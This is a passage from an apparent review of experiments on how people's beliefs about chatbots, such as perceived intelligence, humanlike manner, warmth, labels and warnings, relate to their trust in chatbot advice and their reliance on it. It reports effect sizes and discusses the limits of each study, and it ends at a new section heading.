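In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI and then rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). Each additional correct answer was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower, or half a point for ten answers. The pattern also appeared across 27 countries. People polled by Ipsos in 2021 agreed less with positive statements about AI in countries where more people had AI skills, even after allowing for income, education and life expectancy.

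In a study of 1,000 people, those who scored lower on knowledge of AI were slightly keener on AI products, even though they rated AI as less capable and feared it more. They were also more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe at what it does. Tully and colleagues argue that this sense of magic explains their enthusiasm. If so, people can be eager to use AI without having a high opinion of its abilities.

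The result depends on the task. In the last study, 1,006 people chose between AI and a human for various tasks. People who knew less about AI were more inclined to choose it for tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, such as a sense of humour. The pattern reversed for tasks that people and machines can both do by logic or calculation.

These studies measured knowledge without changing it, so other differences between people could explain the link. Careless answers could also produce part of it. In another of the studies, with 401 participants, those who scored lower on a test reported using AI tools more often. But someone who clicks at random will fail the test and also report using tools they have never tried. Among the undergraduates, 42% failed an attention check, although excluding them did not change the conclusion.

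### Beliefs and advice-taking in the same people

The findings so far are all self-reports, but the experiment by Colombatto and colleagues also recorded what the same 410 participants did. For each of 40 questions, such as "Which country has a larger population: Colombia or Germany?", participants gave an answer, saw one labelled as ChatGPT's, and could then change their own. The advice actually came from one of ten earlier participants.

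The participants' first answers were right 62.7% of the time, and the advice was right 62.5% of the time. The two conflicted on 38.6% of questions, or about 15 of the 40. Participants switched in 58.3% of these conflicts, or about nine times each. Their final accuracy was 63.1%, almost unchanged.

Each question had two options, so every switch either corrected a mistake or created one. Since accuracy barely changed, nearly half of the switches must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Participants could not expect to do better by switching more often, because the adviser was no more accurate than they were.

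Participants rated ChatGPT higher for intelligence (an average of 59 out of 100) than for experience, or the ability to feel (12). Those who gave higher intelligence ratings took more advice, while those who gave higher experience ratings took less. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional adviser to be biased or unpredictable. They add that people might value the ability to feel in an adviser on personal matters such as relationships, which the task did not cover.

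People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT did not take more of its advice. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.10), and the data gave strong evidence against a positive one. They did, however, say that they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25). Using the trust questionnaire alone would therefore have suggested a link with reliance that did not appear in participants' behaviour.

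People who said they trusted ChatGPT on this task did take more of its advice (a correlation of 0.58). But trust and advice-taking were related differently to other beliefs and habits. In Rainie and Husser's survey, for instance, stated trust rose steeply with use, but in this study people who used chatbots more did not take significantly more advice.

### How large the difference is

Colombatto and colleagues fitted a regression, an equation that predicts the percentage of conflicts in which a person switches from her two ratings:

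*switching = constant + 0.31 × intelligence − 1.04 × experience + 0.01 × intelligence × experience*

If two people both think that ChatGPT feels almost nothing, but one rates its intelligence at 40 and the other at 80, the equation predicts that the second will switch about 12 percentage points more often (0.31 × 40). That is about two extra switches over the task's 15 conflicts. The estimate is imprecise, because the 95% confidence interval for 0.31 runs from 0.15 to 0.46, which corresponds to a difference of 6 to 18 points.

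The last term in the equation, the interaction, makes the effect of one rating depend on the other. If both people rate ChatGPT's experience at the average of 12, the number to multiply by 40 becomes 0.31 + 0.01 × 12, or 0.43, and the predicted difference grows to about 17 points. But the interaction was not statistically significant, so its true value could be zero. The 12-point estimate is reasonable for people who attribute no feeling to ChatGPT, but may be less accurate for others.

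The interaction matters more for reading the −1.04, which looks like a far stronger effect than 0.31. It describes someone who rates ChatGPT's intelligence at zero, which is below the bottom of the scale. At the average intelligence rating of 59, the figure becomes −1.04 + 0.59, or −0.45. A person who rates experience ten points higher than another would then switch about 4.5 points less often. (These calculations assume that the equation uses the raw ratings. If the researchers first subtracted the averages, 0.31 and −1.04 already describe people whose other rating is average.)

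### Cause and accuracy

The two people in this example differ in more than their opinion of ChatGPT. Someone who knows little geography might switch often because she doubts her own answers, and might also be more impressed by a system that seems to know everything. Good advice from ChatGPT in the past could also explain both the high rating and the frequent switching. The result does not show that raising one person's rating by 40 points would make her switch 12 points more often.

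Two other explanations are less likely. About half the participants rated ChatGPT before the task and the rest afterwards, and the average intelligence ratings were similar (58 and 60), so there is little sign that the task itself changed what they thought of it. A habit of choosing high numbers could link the ratings with one another, but it would not easily explain why intelligence and experience ratings had opposite relationships with switching.

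None of these studies established whether anyone overestimated chatbots. A respondent who says that AI is smarter than she is may be correct. To find out whether people overestimate a chatbot, researchers would have to compare what they expect it to get right with what it does get right.

In the population task, participants may even have trusted the advice too little, given that they thought it came from ChatGPT. The real ChatGPT would probably have answered far more than 62.5% of such questions correctly. If it had been right 95% of the time, and its errors had been independent of the participants', it would have been right in about 92% of the cases where they disagreed. Switching to its answer every time would then have been sensible, but the advice in this experiment came from someone who knew no more than the participant did.

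## Experiments that change what people are told about a chatbot

When researchers described the same chatbot differently to different people, the descriptions often changed how people rated it but had little effect on whether they accepted its answers.

### Machines, tools or companions

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed videos about language models to American adults with no special knowledge of AI. In the first study, in November 2024, each of the 470 participants saw either no video or one that presented the models as machines, tools or companions. The machine video explained how models generate text, the tool video described the tasks that models suit, and the companion video described models as possible social partners with their own intentions. All three lasted under five minutes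 and had the same narrator, introduction and ending.

Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities. For cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, the average was 5.00 in the companion group and 4.47 in the other groups. For capacities the researchers called emotional, the averages were 2.15 and 1.62. This category is broader than perceived experience because it includes free will, intentions and self-awareness. The overall difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities the companion video had mentioned, so participants were not just repeating what they had heard.

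People who believed the models had greater mental capacities did not trust them more. Average trust in the models' output was lowest in the companion group (4.31 out of 7) and highest in the tool group (4.77).

In the second study, in August 2025, 604 new participants answered eight factual questions, such as whether all people are born with fingerprints. Each question had two possible answers, and participants read a response from "Theta", a fictitious language model, before choosing one. Half of Theta's responses were right and half were wrong. Half of the right responses and half of the wrong ones also contradicted themselves. One stated that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that the government had completely banned diving there.

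The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but it hardly affected the answers. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 76.6% of the time in the companion group, 75.8% with no video, 75.1% in the machine group and 74.4% in the tool group. These differences were not statistically significant.

Contradictions had a much larger effect. Across all groups, participants agreed with 85% of the consistent responses and 62% of the contradictory ones. In the machine group the figures were 87% and 57%, a significantly wider gap. The machine video thus changed behaviour without changing ratings of mental capacities, the belief that the researchers measured. Learning how a model produces text may have made people look harder for contradictions.

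Spotting contradictions did not help participants find the right answer, because Theta's contradictory responses were right as often as its consistent ones. Participants were right about 45% of the time with either kind of response, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers had chosen questions that few people could answer, and some participants probably held misconceptions about the topics.

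### How large an effect to expect

Chen and colleagues also found that participants who gave the models' cognitive capacities higher ratings agreed with Theta more often. Each extra point on the seven-point scale multiplied the odds of agreeing by about 1.18, which would raise a 75% agreement rate to about 78%. Ratings of emotional capacities did not predict agreement.

The companion video raised cognitive ratings by about half a point. If the link with agreement is causal, the video should have raised agreement by only about 1.5 percentage points. Agreement in the companion group was about 1.5 points above the average of the other three groups, but each group had only about 150 people answering eight questions, and chance would often produce a gap of that size. The results make a large effect unlikely, but the experiment was too small to tell a small effect from none.

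A more persuasive video might not have much more effect. At the same rate, cognitive ratings would have to rise by about four points for agreement to rise from 75% to 85%, but they already averaged more than 5 out of 7 in the second study. Experiments that try to lower perceived intelligence could move the ratings further.

There is little sign that the effects of the two beliefs cancelled each other out, because emotional ratings in this experiment did not predict agreement in either direction. They could have cancelled out, since the video raised cognitive and emotional ratings by about the same amount, and Colombatto and colleagues found that the two had opposite links with advice-taking.

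Reading eight of Theta's responses, half of them contradictory, also changed what people believed, undoing much of the video's effect. In the companion group, participants who rated the models' cognitive capacities before answering the questions gave an average of 5.83, compared with 5.41 among those who rated them afterwards.

### Caring and manipulative motives

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) changed what people believed about a chatbot's motives instead of its abilities. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 participants talked to a mental health chatbot for about 30 minutes to decide whether to recommend it to a friend. The researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about users' well-being, another that it would try to deceive them, and a third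 that it had no motives. Half of each group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, and half to a version of ELIZA.

People were more likely to believe the flattering description than the unflattering one. MIT News reports that 88% of the first group believed the chatbot was caring, only 44% of the second believed it had bad motives, and 79% of the third thought it was neutral. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) gives 24% for the second group. By either figure, most of that group did not believe the description, perhaps because nothing in the conversation supported it.

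Participants in the first group also rated the chatbot's mental health advice more highly. Those who believed it was caring wrote to it in a more positive tone, and its replies became more positive in turn. The reverse happened when people thought it was manipulative, and the difference in tone grew as the conversations went on. According to Scientific American, this feedback did not occur with ELIZA.

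The feedback makes the ratings harder to interpret. Everyone who used GPT-3 talked to the same program, but people with different expectations received different replies, so some may have rated the chatbot highly because their conversation really was more pleasant. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by preparing Theta's responses in advance, but their participants could not influence the chatbot as people do in ordinary use.

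If the strongest version of the theory of automatic social responses were right, describing a chatbot differently should hardly change how people treat it. The change in tone counts against that version. It does not show that people who believed the chatbot had a caring motive would act on worse advice. MIT News mentions this danger, but the findings it reports are about ratings and the tone of conversations.

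### Imaginary AI assistance

Some researchers have tested whether people respond to nonexistent AI assistance as patients may respond to a placebo, feeling better because they expect to. The systems in these experiments were not chatbots, and participants judged their own performance instead of deciding whether to accept an answer.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave people word puzzles. The analysis of the first experiment included 255 participants in three groups. One group expected no help, another expected an AI to adjust the difficulty to their mistakes, and the third expected an AI to read their heart rate and emotions through a webcam. All three groups actually solved the same puzzles without any adjustment.

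The webcam system was meant to seem more intelligent, but only people with the simpler system expected to do significantly better than those with no help. The simpler system's users also rated their assistant as more useful than the webcam group rated theirs. Making a system sound more sophisticated therefore did not reliably raise people's expectations of it.

In a second experiment, 75 people tried 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam system and 40 without it. They expected to solve about 24 with it and 21 without, but solved about 24 both times. Afterwards they still thought they had done better with the AI, since they had no clear way to see what difference it made.

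Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, tried to lower expectations. Participants had to identify letters that flashed briefly on a screen. Some read that an AI system had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress. Others read that it was unreliable and had worsened performance and increased stress, though again there was no AI.

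The 64 people in the analysis were optimistic whichever description they had read. On average, they estimated their score at 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. They also responded slightly faster when the screen showed that the AI was active (604 milliseconds on average, compared with 611), although only 27 said afterwards that they had fully believed in it.

A follow-up study suggests that part of the problem was that people had not taken in the negative description. Kloft and colleagues showed it to 90 people online and required 46 of them to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. Those 46 expected only about 3 more correct answers out of 200 with the AI than without it, while the other 44 expected about 20 more. But even the 46 expected to be faster and do better overall with the AI.

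### The same advice under a different name

Whereas Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm with earlier participants, later experiments compared a chatbot with someone more qualified.

In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), 118 students at the University of California, Berkeley, answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions from 25 academic subjects. The advice came from GPT-3.5, a model related to the original ChatGPT, but some students were told it came from an "AI chatbot" and others that it came from an "expert". Students stated their confidence in each option before and after seeing the advice. Zhang defined weight on advice as the change in a student's confidence in the recommended option, divided by the largest increase possible, so going from 40% to 60% counted as a third.

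The label made no significant difference. Students who saw no written justification gave the advice about 3 percentage points less weight with the "expert" label, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about 14 points less to 9 more. The study therefore does not rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

Students did respond to evidence of accuracy. They saw the right answer after every question, so they could track how often the adviser had been right. When that record suggested the adviser was 10 points more accurate, students gave the chatbot's advice about 6 points more weight and the expert's about 5 points more. Zhang calculated that they still gave the advice less than half the weight it deserved and would have scored better by trusting it more.

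*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested advice on a moral question, which had no correct answer to reveal to participants. In May 2023, the researchers asked 1,269 people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Before answering, participants read advice written by ChatGPT and labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or a moral adviser. Some also saw reasons for the advice.

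| Label and form of advice | Said pushing is right, after advice to push | Said pushing is right, after advice not to push | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with reasons | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral adviser, without reasons | 78% | 19% | 59 |
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% | 54 |

The advice had a large effect under either label, and Krügel and colleagues found no significant difference between the labels. But the effect was somewhat smaller with the ChatGPT label, and they tested advice for and against pushing separately, which makes such a difference harder to detect.

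The label did change how people rated the adviser, with ChatGPT given less moral authority than the moral adviser (2.28 compared with 2.91, on a scale from 0 to 6). But among people who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT found the same words more plausible than those who thought they came from the moral adviser. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any way out of a painful choice and then find a justification. If so, a high opinion of a chatbot's advice may result from following it, which is a problem for any study that measures opinions only afterwards.

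*AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, reports a February 2024 experiment in which 1,059 people in Germany read the same information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, supposedly from either a chatbot or a professor. On seven-point scales, they rated the professor as more trustworthy (5.64 compared with 5.11) and the professor's information as more credible (5.38 compared with 4.96). The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to see a machine as more objective. The study did not measure whether anyone would follow the advice.

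The machine thus did better than the earlier participants in Logg and colleagues' experiment, about as well as an unnamed expert, and worse than a professor. The tasks also differed, but the result of a label experiment depends on which human the researchers choose for comparison. These experiments measure people's opinion of AI relative to that human, so they only indirectly test what happens when people think a chatbot is more intelligent.

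### Warnings and news stories

Many chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. In their first sunscreen experiment, in October 2023, Greussing and colleagues showed 508 people a conversation with a fictitious chatbot. About half also read a warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be of poor quality. This warning had no significant effect on how trustworthy participants found the chatbot or how credible they found the information.

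Some participants may not have noticed the warning, since 55% failed a check on whether they remembered receiving information about the chatbot's data. Leaving these people out did not change the result. Participants' existing attitudes to chatbots were much more closely related to their ratings of trustworthiness than the warning was. The effect size was 0.55 for existing attitudes and 0.07 for the warning, on a common measure for which 0.1 is small and 0.4 is large.

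The information in the conversation was correct, so the experiment does not show whether a warning would help people reject false information. A warning that made people doubt everything a chatbot told them would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

News coverage may have even less influence. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, gave 529 people news stories that described language models either in human terms or as computation. The wording had no effect on how much thought or feeling readers attributed to the models. Chen and colleagues may have found an effect where Stone did not because their five-minute video about AI companions was a stronger message than a few metaphors in a news story.

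### Accuracy and more advanced models

A more direct test of perceived intelligence would show people the same answers but attribute them to an old or a new model, or to a model that is right 60% or 95% of the time. The chatbot experiments above did neither. The imaginary webcam system came closest to a "more advanced" version, but people did not expect more from it than from the simpler one.

Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies of AI decision aids in which information about a system's accuracy could increase people's reliance on it. A stated accuracy may affect reliance more than a general claim about a model's mind because people can use it to judge how often to expect a right answer on the task at hand. In Lee and See's terms, it has more functional specificity. The students' response to their adviser's record fits this explanation, although Zhang had not planned that analysis in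 advance.

### Why beliefs can change without behaviour

Under the decision model described earlier, a new belief about a chatbot should change a person's answer only if it changes whether she thinks the chatbot is more accurate than she is. For example, someone who has no idea which of two options is right will give the chatbot's answer whether she thinks the chatbot is 70% or 90% accurate, though she will be more confident at 90%.

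The same change would matter to someone who is right 80% of the time, because it would take the chatbot from below her accuracy to above it. Questions that people cannot answer or check are therefore a poor test of whether beliefs affect behaviour. Researchers would learn more by asking questions people know something about, or by recording whether people check the answers.

People also judge a response by what is in it. Chen and colleagues' videos were about language models in general, and participants then read a specific response from a model they had never heard of. A contradiction in that response lowered agreement by 23 percentage points, while average agreement in the four video groups differed by only about 2 points. Reading an answer gives people better evidence about it than a general description of the technology can.

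Most participants had probably formed an opinion of AI before the experiment, so a single message may do little to change it. Years of advertisements and company claims may have more effect outside the laboratory. But people also use chatbots during those years, which may change their opinion in the other direction. Between November 2024 and August 2025, participants' average rating of the same cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22, even though the models were improving. Chen and colleagues suggest growing familiarity as a possible reason. However, they had also changed how they selected participants, from people who knew little about AI to people who seldom used it, so the two samples may have differed from the start.

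## Experiments that make a chatbot more humanlike

Giving a chatbot a more human manner makes people see it as more humanlike and can make them talk to it more, but in most experiments it has not increased their trust. These experiments change the chatbot itself rather than its description, so its replies may also differ in ways other than how human they seem.

### Four versions of one chatbot

In their second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 2,400 people each chat with one of four versions of GPT-4o about everyday subjects. The participants, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil, all knew they were talking to AI.

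The researchers varied the chatbot's "design characteristics" (its appearance and delivery) and its "conversational sociability" (how it treated the user). The humanlike versions had a human emoji and a local first name (Alex in English), wrote informally and varied the speed and length of their replies. The machine-like versions had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a steady, neutral style. The highly sociable versions expressed warmth and empathy, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the less sociable versions kept to facts and the task. Combining these settings gave four versions, each with about 600 users.

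The version with both sets of humanlike features, design characteristics and sociability, scored 0.39 points higher than the version with neither on a five-point scale from machine-like to humanlike (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.52). Design characteristics alone raised the score by 0.20 and sociability alone by 0.18, so the combined effect was about the sum of the two. But the humanlike features had no significant effect on how intelligent, competent or conscious people thought the chatbot was.

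People also sent more messages to the most humanlike version than to the least humanlike one, by a quarter of a standard deviation. The chatbot also wrote more, without being instructed to, so each side's messages may have led the other to write more.

### How much people entrust to a chatbot

After the conversation, participants played a trust game. Each received 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled that amount, and the chatbot decided how much to return. For example, a participant who sent 40 points kept 60, and the chatbot received 120. She finished with 120 points if it returned 60, but only 60 if it returned nothing. The number of points sent is a behavioural measure of trust, because participants lose those points if the chatbot keeps everything.

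People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions (a difference of 0.002 standard deviations). A non-significant difference can mean that a study missed a real effect, so the researchers also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. They set that threshold at 0.2 standard deviations, at which a random person from the more trusting group would send more than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time. The data ruled out differences that large between the versions. Judging by the size of the groups, the true difference between the most and least humanlike versions is probably within about 0.1 standard deviations of zero.

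The researchers wrote an analysis plan but never registered it because of an upload error, so outsiders cannot confirm what they had planned. Three of the four worked for Google, which makes chatbots, although they state that the company had no role in the study.

The game also measures only one kind of trust. Participants knew that the chatbot's goal was to maximise its own points, and a clever player with that goal would return nothing. How much they sent depended on whether they expected it to return points anyway, which has little to do with whether they would believe its answers. However, the humanlike features did not significantly raise trust scores on the questionnaire either, and it included a question about whether the chatbot's information was correct.

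### Differences between countries

An average effect of zero can hide opposite effects in different groups. In Brazil, humanlike features made people more eager to use the chatbot again, more likely to see it as a friend and more likely to report trusting it in the questionnaire. In Japan, the version with humanlike design but low sociability reduced all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may be more familiar with humanlike machines and quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic.

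These results are exploratory. Each version had only about 100 users per country, so the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The researchers also made 108 comparisons, testing three versions against the least humanlike one on six outcomes in six countries. Even if humanlike features had no effect anywhere, about five of these comparisons would be significant by chance. In Japan, the features did not significantly increase how humanlike the chatbot seemed, so people there may have disliked something else, such as the informal tone or the delays.

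### Advice about money and emergencies

A human manner might matter more when people want advice about something important. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people, mostly Americans, ask a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had either a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, either the name David or a code such as "bot#156", and either a human or a machine-like writing style. On a seven-point scale of humanlikeness, the fully humanlike version scored 0.57 points higher than the fully machine-like one. Writing style made the most difference, and the name made almost none.

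None of these features significantly changed trust in the adviser, whether based on its apparent competence ("cognitive trust") or warmth ("affective trust"). The paper still concludes that anthropomorphism reduces perceived risk by increasing trust. That conclusion comes from comparing people who found the adviser more humanlike with people who found it less so, regardless of which version they used. This comparison has the same weakness as a survey, because someone who likes AI may rate the adviser as both more humanlike and more competent.

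In the same comparison, perceived humanlikeness was linked in two opposing ways to how risky people thought the adviser's recommendation was. Each extra point of humanlikeness went with 0.22 points more cognitive trust, and each extra point of cognitive trust went with 0.32 points less perceived risk, so the link through trust amounts to 0.07 points less perceived risk. But among people with equal cognitive trust, each extra point of humanlikeness went with 0.15 points more perceived risk. Overall, each extra point of humanlikeness went with slightly more perceived risk, about 0.08 points. The link through trust was stronger among people who said they knew little about finance, who may be the easiest to mislead.

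The experiment could easily have missed a real effect of the design on trust. If humanlikeness raises cognitive trust at the rate above, the fully humanlike version should have raised it by only about 0.12 points, or 0.14 standard deviations. With about 157 people using each version, the experiment would usually miss a difference that small.

In *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, Kellij and Kerstholt showed 606 Dutch-speaking adults a two-minute video of a first responder asking a chatbot about a fire. Humanlike language made the chatbot seem slightly more humanlike (3.09 out of 5, compared with 2.86), but did not significantly change trust or how likely participants said they were to send a team into the building. The best predictor of trust was how intelligent participants thought the chatbot was. They remembered slightly less of what the humanlike version said, perhaps because it used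 more words.

Participants in both experiments judged advice about imagined situations, such as investing savings or sending a team into a fire. They might act differently in real ones.

### Warmth, empathy and competence

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, examined which aspects of a humanlike manner affect trust. They analysed more than 2,000 short interactions between Google's Gemini 2.0 and 115 people, mostly of student age. For 58 of them, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence. For the other 57, they varied cognitive empathy (working out what someone thinks or feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling) in the same way. Each participant tried all nine combinations and rated each one on seven-point scales.

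| Trait raised from minimal to maximal | Perceived humanlikeness | Perceived competence | Stated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | No significant change | +2.97 | +2.31 |
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.40 | +0.60 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No significant change | No significant change |

Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human but not more competent or trustworthy, much as the humanlike features did in the six-country experiment. The three traits that raised trust also raised perceived competence.

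But perceived competence may not explain all of warmth's effect. When the researchers varied competence, trust rose by about 0.78 points for each point of perceived competence. At that rate, the 0.40-point rise in perceived competence from warmth would add about 0.31 points of trust, roughly half the observed increase. The same calculation for cognitive empathy gives a predicted increase of 0.62 points, slightly more than the 0.50 observed. These estimates are rough because they assume perceived competence affects trust at the same rate whatever causes it.

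Almost all of warmth's effect on trust came from the increase from minimal to medium warmth, and going from medium to maximal added nothing significant. People may trust a cold chatbot less than an ordinary polite one, but gain little trust in a polite one when it becomes more effusive. Most chatbots are already polite, which could explain why making them warmer often has no effect on trust.

The large effect of competence may also come from participants noticing worse answers, which a chatbot gives when told to be less capable, rather than from their beliefs about it. The topic of conversation had a different effect. People rated the chatbot as more humanlike when they discussed relationships or healthy living than when they discussed biology or history, but they did not trust it more.

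### Voice, pronouns and age

Adding speech is another way to make a chatbot seem human without changing its words. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data from 1,485 American adults in an earlier experiment. Each read 20 prepared questions and answers about cooking, travel, careers, health disorders and medication. About half also heard a synthetic female voice read the answers. Separately, the researchers introduced the answers with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

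The voice made the system seem slightly more humanlike and competent, and people rated its answers as slightly more accurate. But the voice did not significantly change how risky they thought the answers were or whether they intended to check them elsewhere. The effect on perceived competence was no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for education, ethnicity and gender, although the effect on perceived accuracy remained. The system's use of "I" made no difference, perhaps because the introduction was the same every time and people stopped reading it.

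All the answers were accurate, so the voice moved people's ratings in the right direction. The experiment does not show whether a voice would also make false answers more convincing.

Age had clearer effects than the pronoun. People aged 18 to 26 gave below-average ratings for humanlikeness, trustworthiness and accuracy. Those aged 58 to 77 found the system more humanlike than average but its answers less accurate, so seeing it as humanlike did not make them believe it more. Older people were more inclined than younger ones to check answers about health and medication, but less inclined to check those about cooking and travel. Cohn and colleagues point out that older people are more likely to take several medicines, so a wrong answer could harm them more.

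### Warm answers and the decision to check them

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) recorded what 199 people did, rather than what they intended to do, when a chatbot helped them with six difficult multiple-choice questions. The chatbot, based on GPT-4.1, initially gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. Some people used a neutral version, and others used a warm version that reworded the neutral answers, opening with "Amazing question!", adding emojis and ending with an offer to discuss the topic further. Participants could check the answers by searching the web or asking another AI system, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

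Whether people checked websites other than AI tools depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants did so for all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. The chatbot's warmth did not significantly change how often people checked or how many questions they got right.

Warmth made people more likely to choose the chatbot's answer when that answer was wrong (p = 0.03). The odds of agreeing roughly doubled, which would raise a 35% chance of agreement to about 53%. Yazan and colleagues suggest that when sources conflict, warmth makes people favour the chatbot without noticing. Only seven participants mentioned warmth when asked how they had decided whether to trust the answers, and four saw it as a bad sign.

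The evidence for this explanation is weak. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large, but not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Warmth may therefore make people agree more in general, although the effect across all answers was not significant either (p = 0.077). The analysis also adjusted for people's trust in chatbots and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot, which they rated after seeing its answers. If warmth changed those ratings, adjusting for them could distort the estimate of its effect.

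People's beliefs about how hard a question was for the chatbot predicted whether they agreed with its answer much better than warmth did. Those who thought the question was hard were less likely to agree. In Lee and See's terms, this belief has high functional specificity, because it is about the chatbot's ability on one question. But specific beliefs help only if they are accurate, and here the belief was linked to rejecting right answers as well as wrong ones. Disagreeing may also have led to the belief, since someone who found a different answer online might then decide that the question had been hard for the chatbot.

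### Expressions of uncertainty

A chatbot can also sound human by admitting doubt, which, unlike a friendly tone, can help the user judge how likely an answer is to be right. In 2024, Kim, Liao and colleagues tested different wordings of doubt in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. According to Kellij and Kerstholt, first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but...") reduced people's confidence in the system, while an impersonal version ("It's not clear, but...") did not seem to.

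Participants in that study answered medical questions and could consult other sources. Yazan and colleagues report that searching the web made people's answers more accurate, but that people with AI still did worse overall than people without it. That comparison depends on how often the AI was wrong, so it is a poor guide to current models.

Kellij and Kerstholt later tested whether numbers and colours, instead of wording, affected trust in the chatbot. Before watching the emergency video, some participants read that the chatbot was about 75% correct. Others read this and also saw its more and less certain statements in different shades of blue. The rest received no information about its reliability. Neither kind of information significantly changed trust.

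People may have learned little from the 75% figure, because those who received no information already estimated the chatbot's reliability at about 69% on average, while those who had read the figure estimated it at 70% or 71%. Only 51% of those given the figure alone, and 62% of those who also saw the colours, remembered receiving any information. The experiment is therefore not a close replication of the 2024 study, and it does not show that expressing doubt in words has no effect.

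Average trust may be the wrong measure of whether a signal of uncertainty works, because a useful signal should make people rely less on doubtful statements and more on certain ones, which could leave their overall trust unchanged. Kellij and Kerstholt cite a 2023 study by Spatharioti and colleagues in which colour highlighting made people more accurate in search tasks, although they did not rate the system as more reliable.

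### Does a human manner work through perceived competence?

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues propose that a humanlike manner increases trust only when people also think the chatbot is competent and shares their goals. The table compares the experiments on competence.

| Change to the chatbot | Perceived humanlikeness | Perceived competence | Stated trust | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
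| Humanlike design and sociability (Schimmelpfennig and colleagues) | Higher | No significant change | No significant change | More messages, same amount entrusted |
| Human photograph, name and writing style (Reani and colleagues) | Higher | Measured only as part of trust | No significant change | Not measured |
| Humanlike language (Kellij and Kerstholt) | Higher | Similar average ratings | No significant change | Not measured |
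| Warmth (Kadambi and colleagues) | Higher | Higher | Higher | Not measured |
| Affective empathy (Kadambi and colleagues) | Higher | No significant change | No significant change | Not measured |
| Voice (Cohn and colleagues) | Higher | Slightly higher | Answers rated more accurate | Not measured |
| Warm wording (Yazan and colleagues) | Not measured | Not measured | Effect not reported | More agreement with wrong answers, same amount of checking |

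The results for stated trust fit the proposal. In experiments where perceived competence rose, people also rated trust or accuracy higher, and where it stayed the same, trust did too. But participants rated both competence and trust in the same questionnaire, and people who call a chatbot capable will tend to say they trust it.

The proposal remains largely untested for behaviour. The experiments in which perceived competence rose did not track what people did with the answers, and the experiment in which people accepted more wrong answers did not measure perceived competence. The chatbot's "Amazing question!" may have made it seem more capable, or made disagreeing with it feel rude, as the theory of automatic social responses would predict.

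Making a chatbot more humanlike can change how people behave towards it without making it seem more competent. People sent more messages to a more humanlike chatbot even though they did not think it was more intelligent. Longer conversations give a chatbot more chances to influence people, and a trust game with a single decision would not detect this gradual effect.

To test the proposal properly, researchers could vary a chatbot's manner and its visible record of accuracy separately while keeping its answers the same, then count how many wrong answers people accept. They would also need to test spoken conversation, since a voice reading prepared text is much less humanlike than one that responds to what people say.

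Higher stakes could change the result in either direction. Participants in the voice experiment were more inclined to check answers about medication than about cooking, so people may be less swayed by a chatbot's manner when a mistake could harm them. But someone who is frightened or short of time may be unable to check, and may then rely mostly on the chatbot's manner.

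## Experiments on following a chatbot's wrong answers

People often follow a chatbot's wrong answers, sometimes giving up right answers they were sure of. They become more cautious when they learn that its earlier advice was wrong. Most experiments on this vary the chatbot's accuracy rather than people's beliefs about it, so they give only indirect evidence of the effects of those beliefs.

### A robot guide in a smoke-filled building

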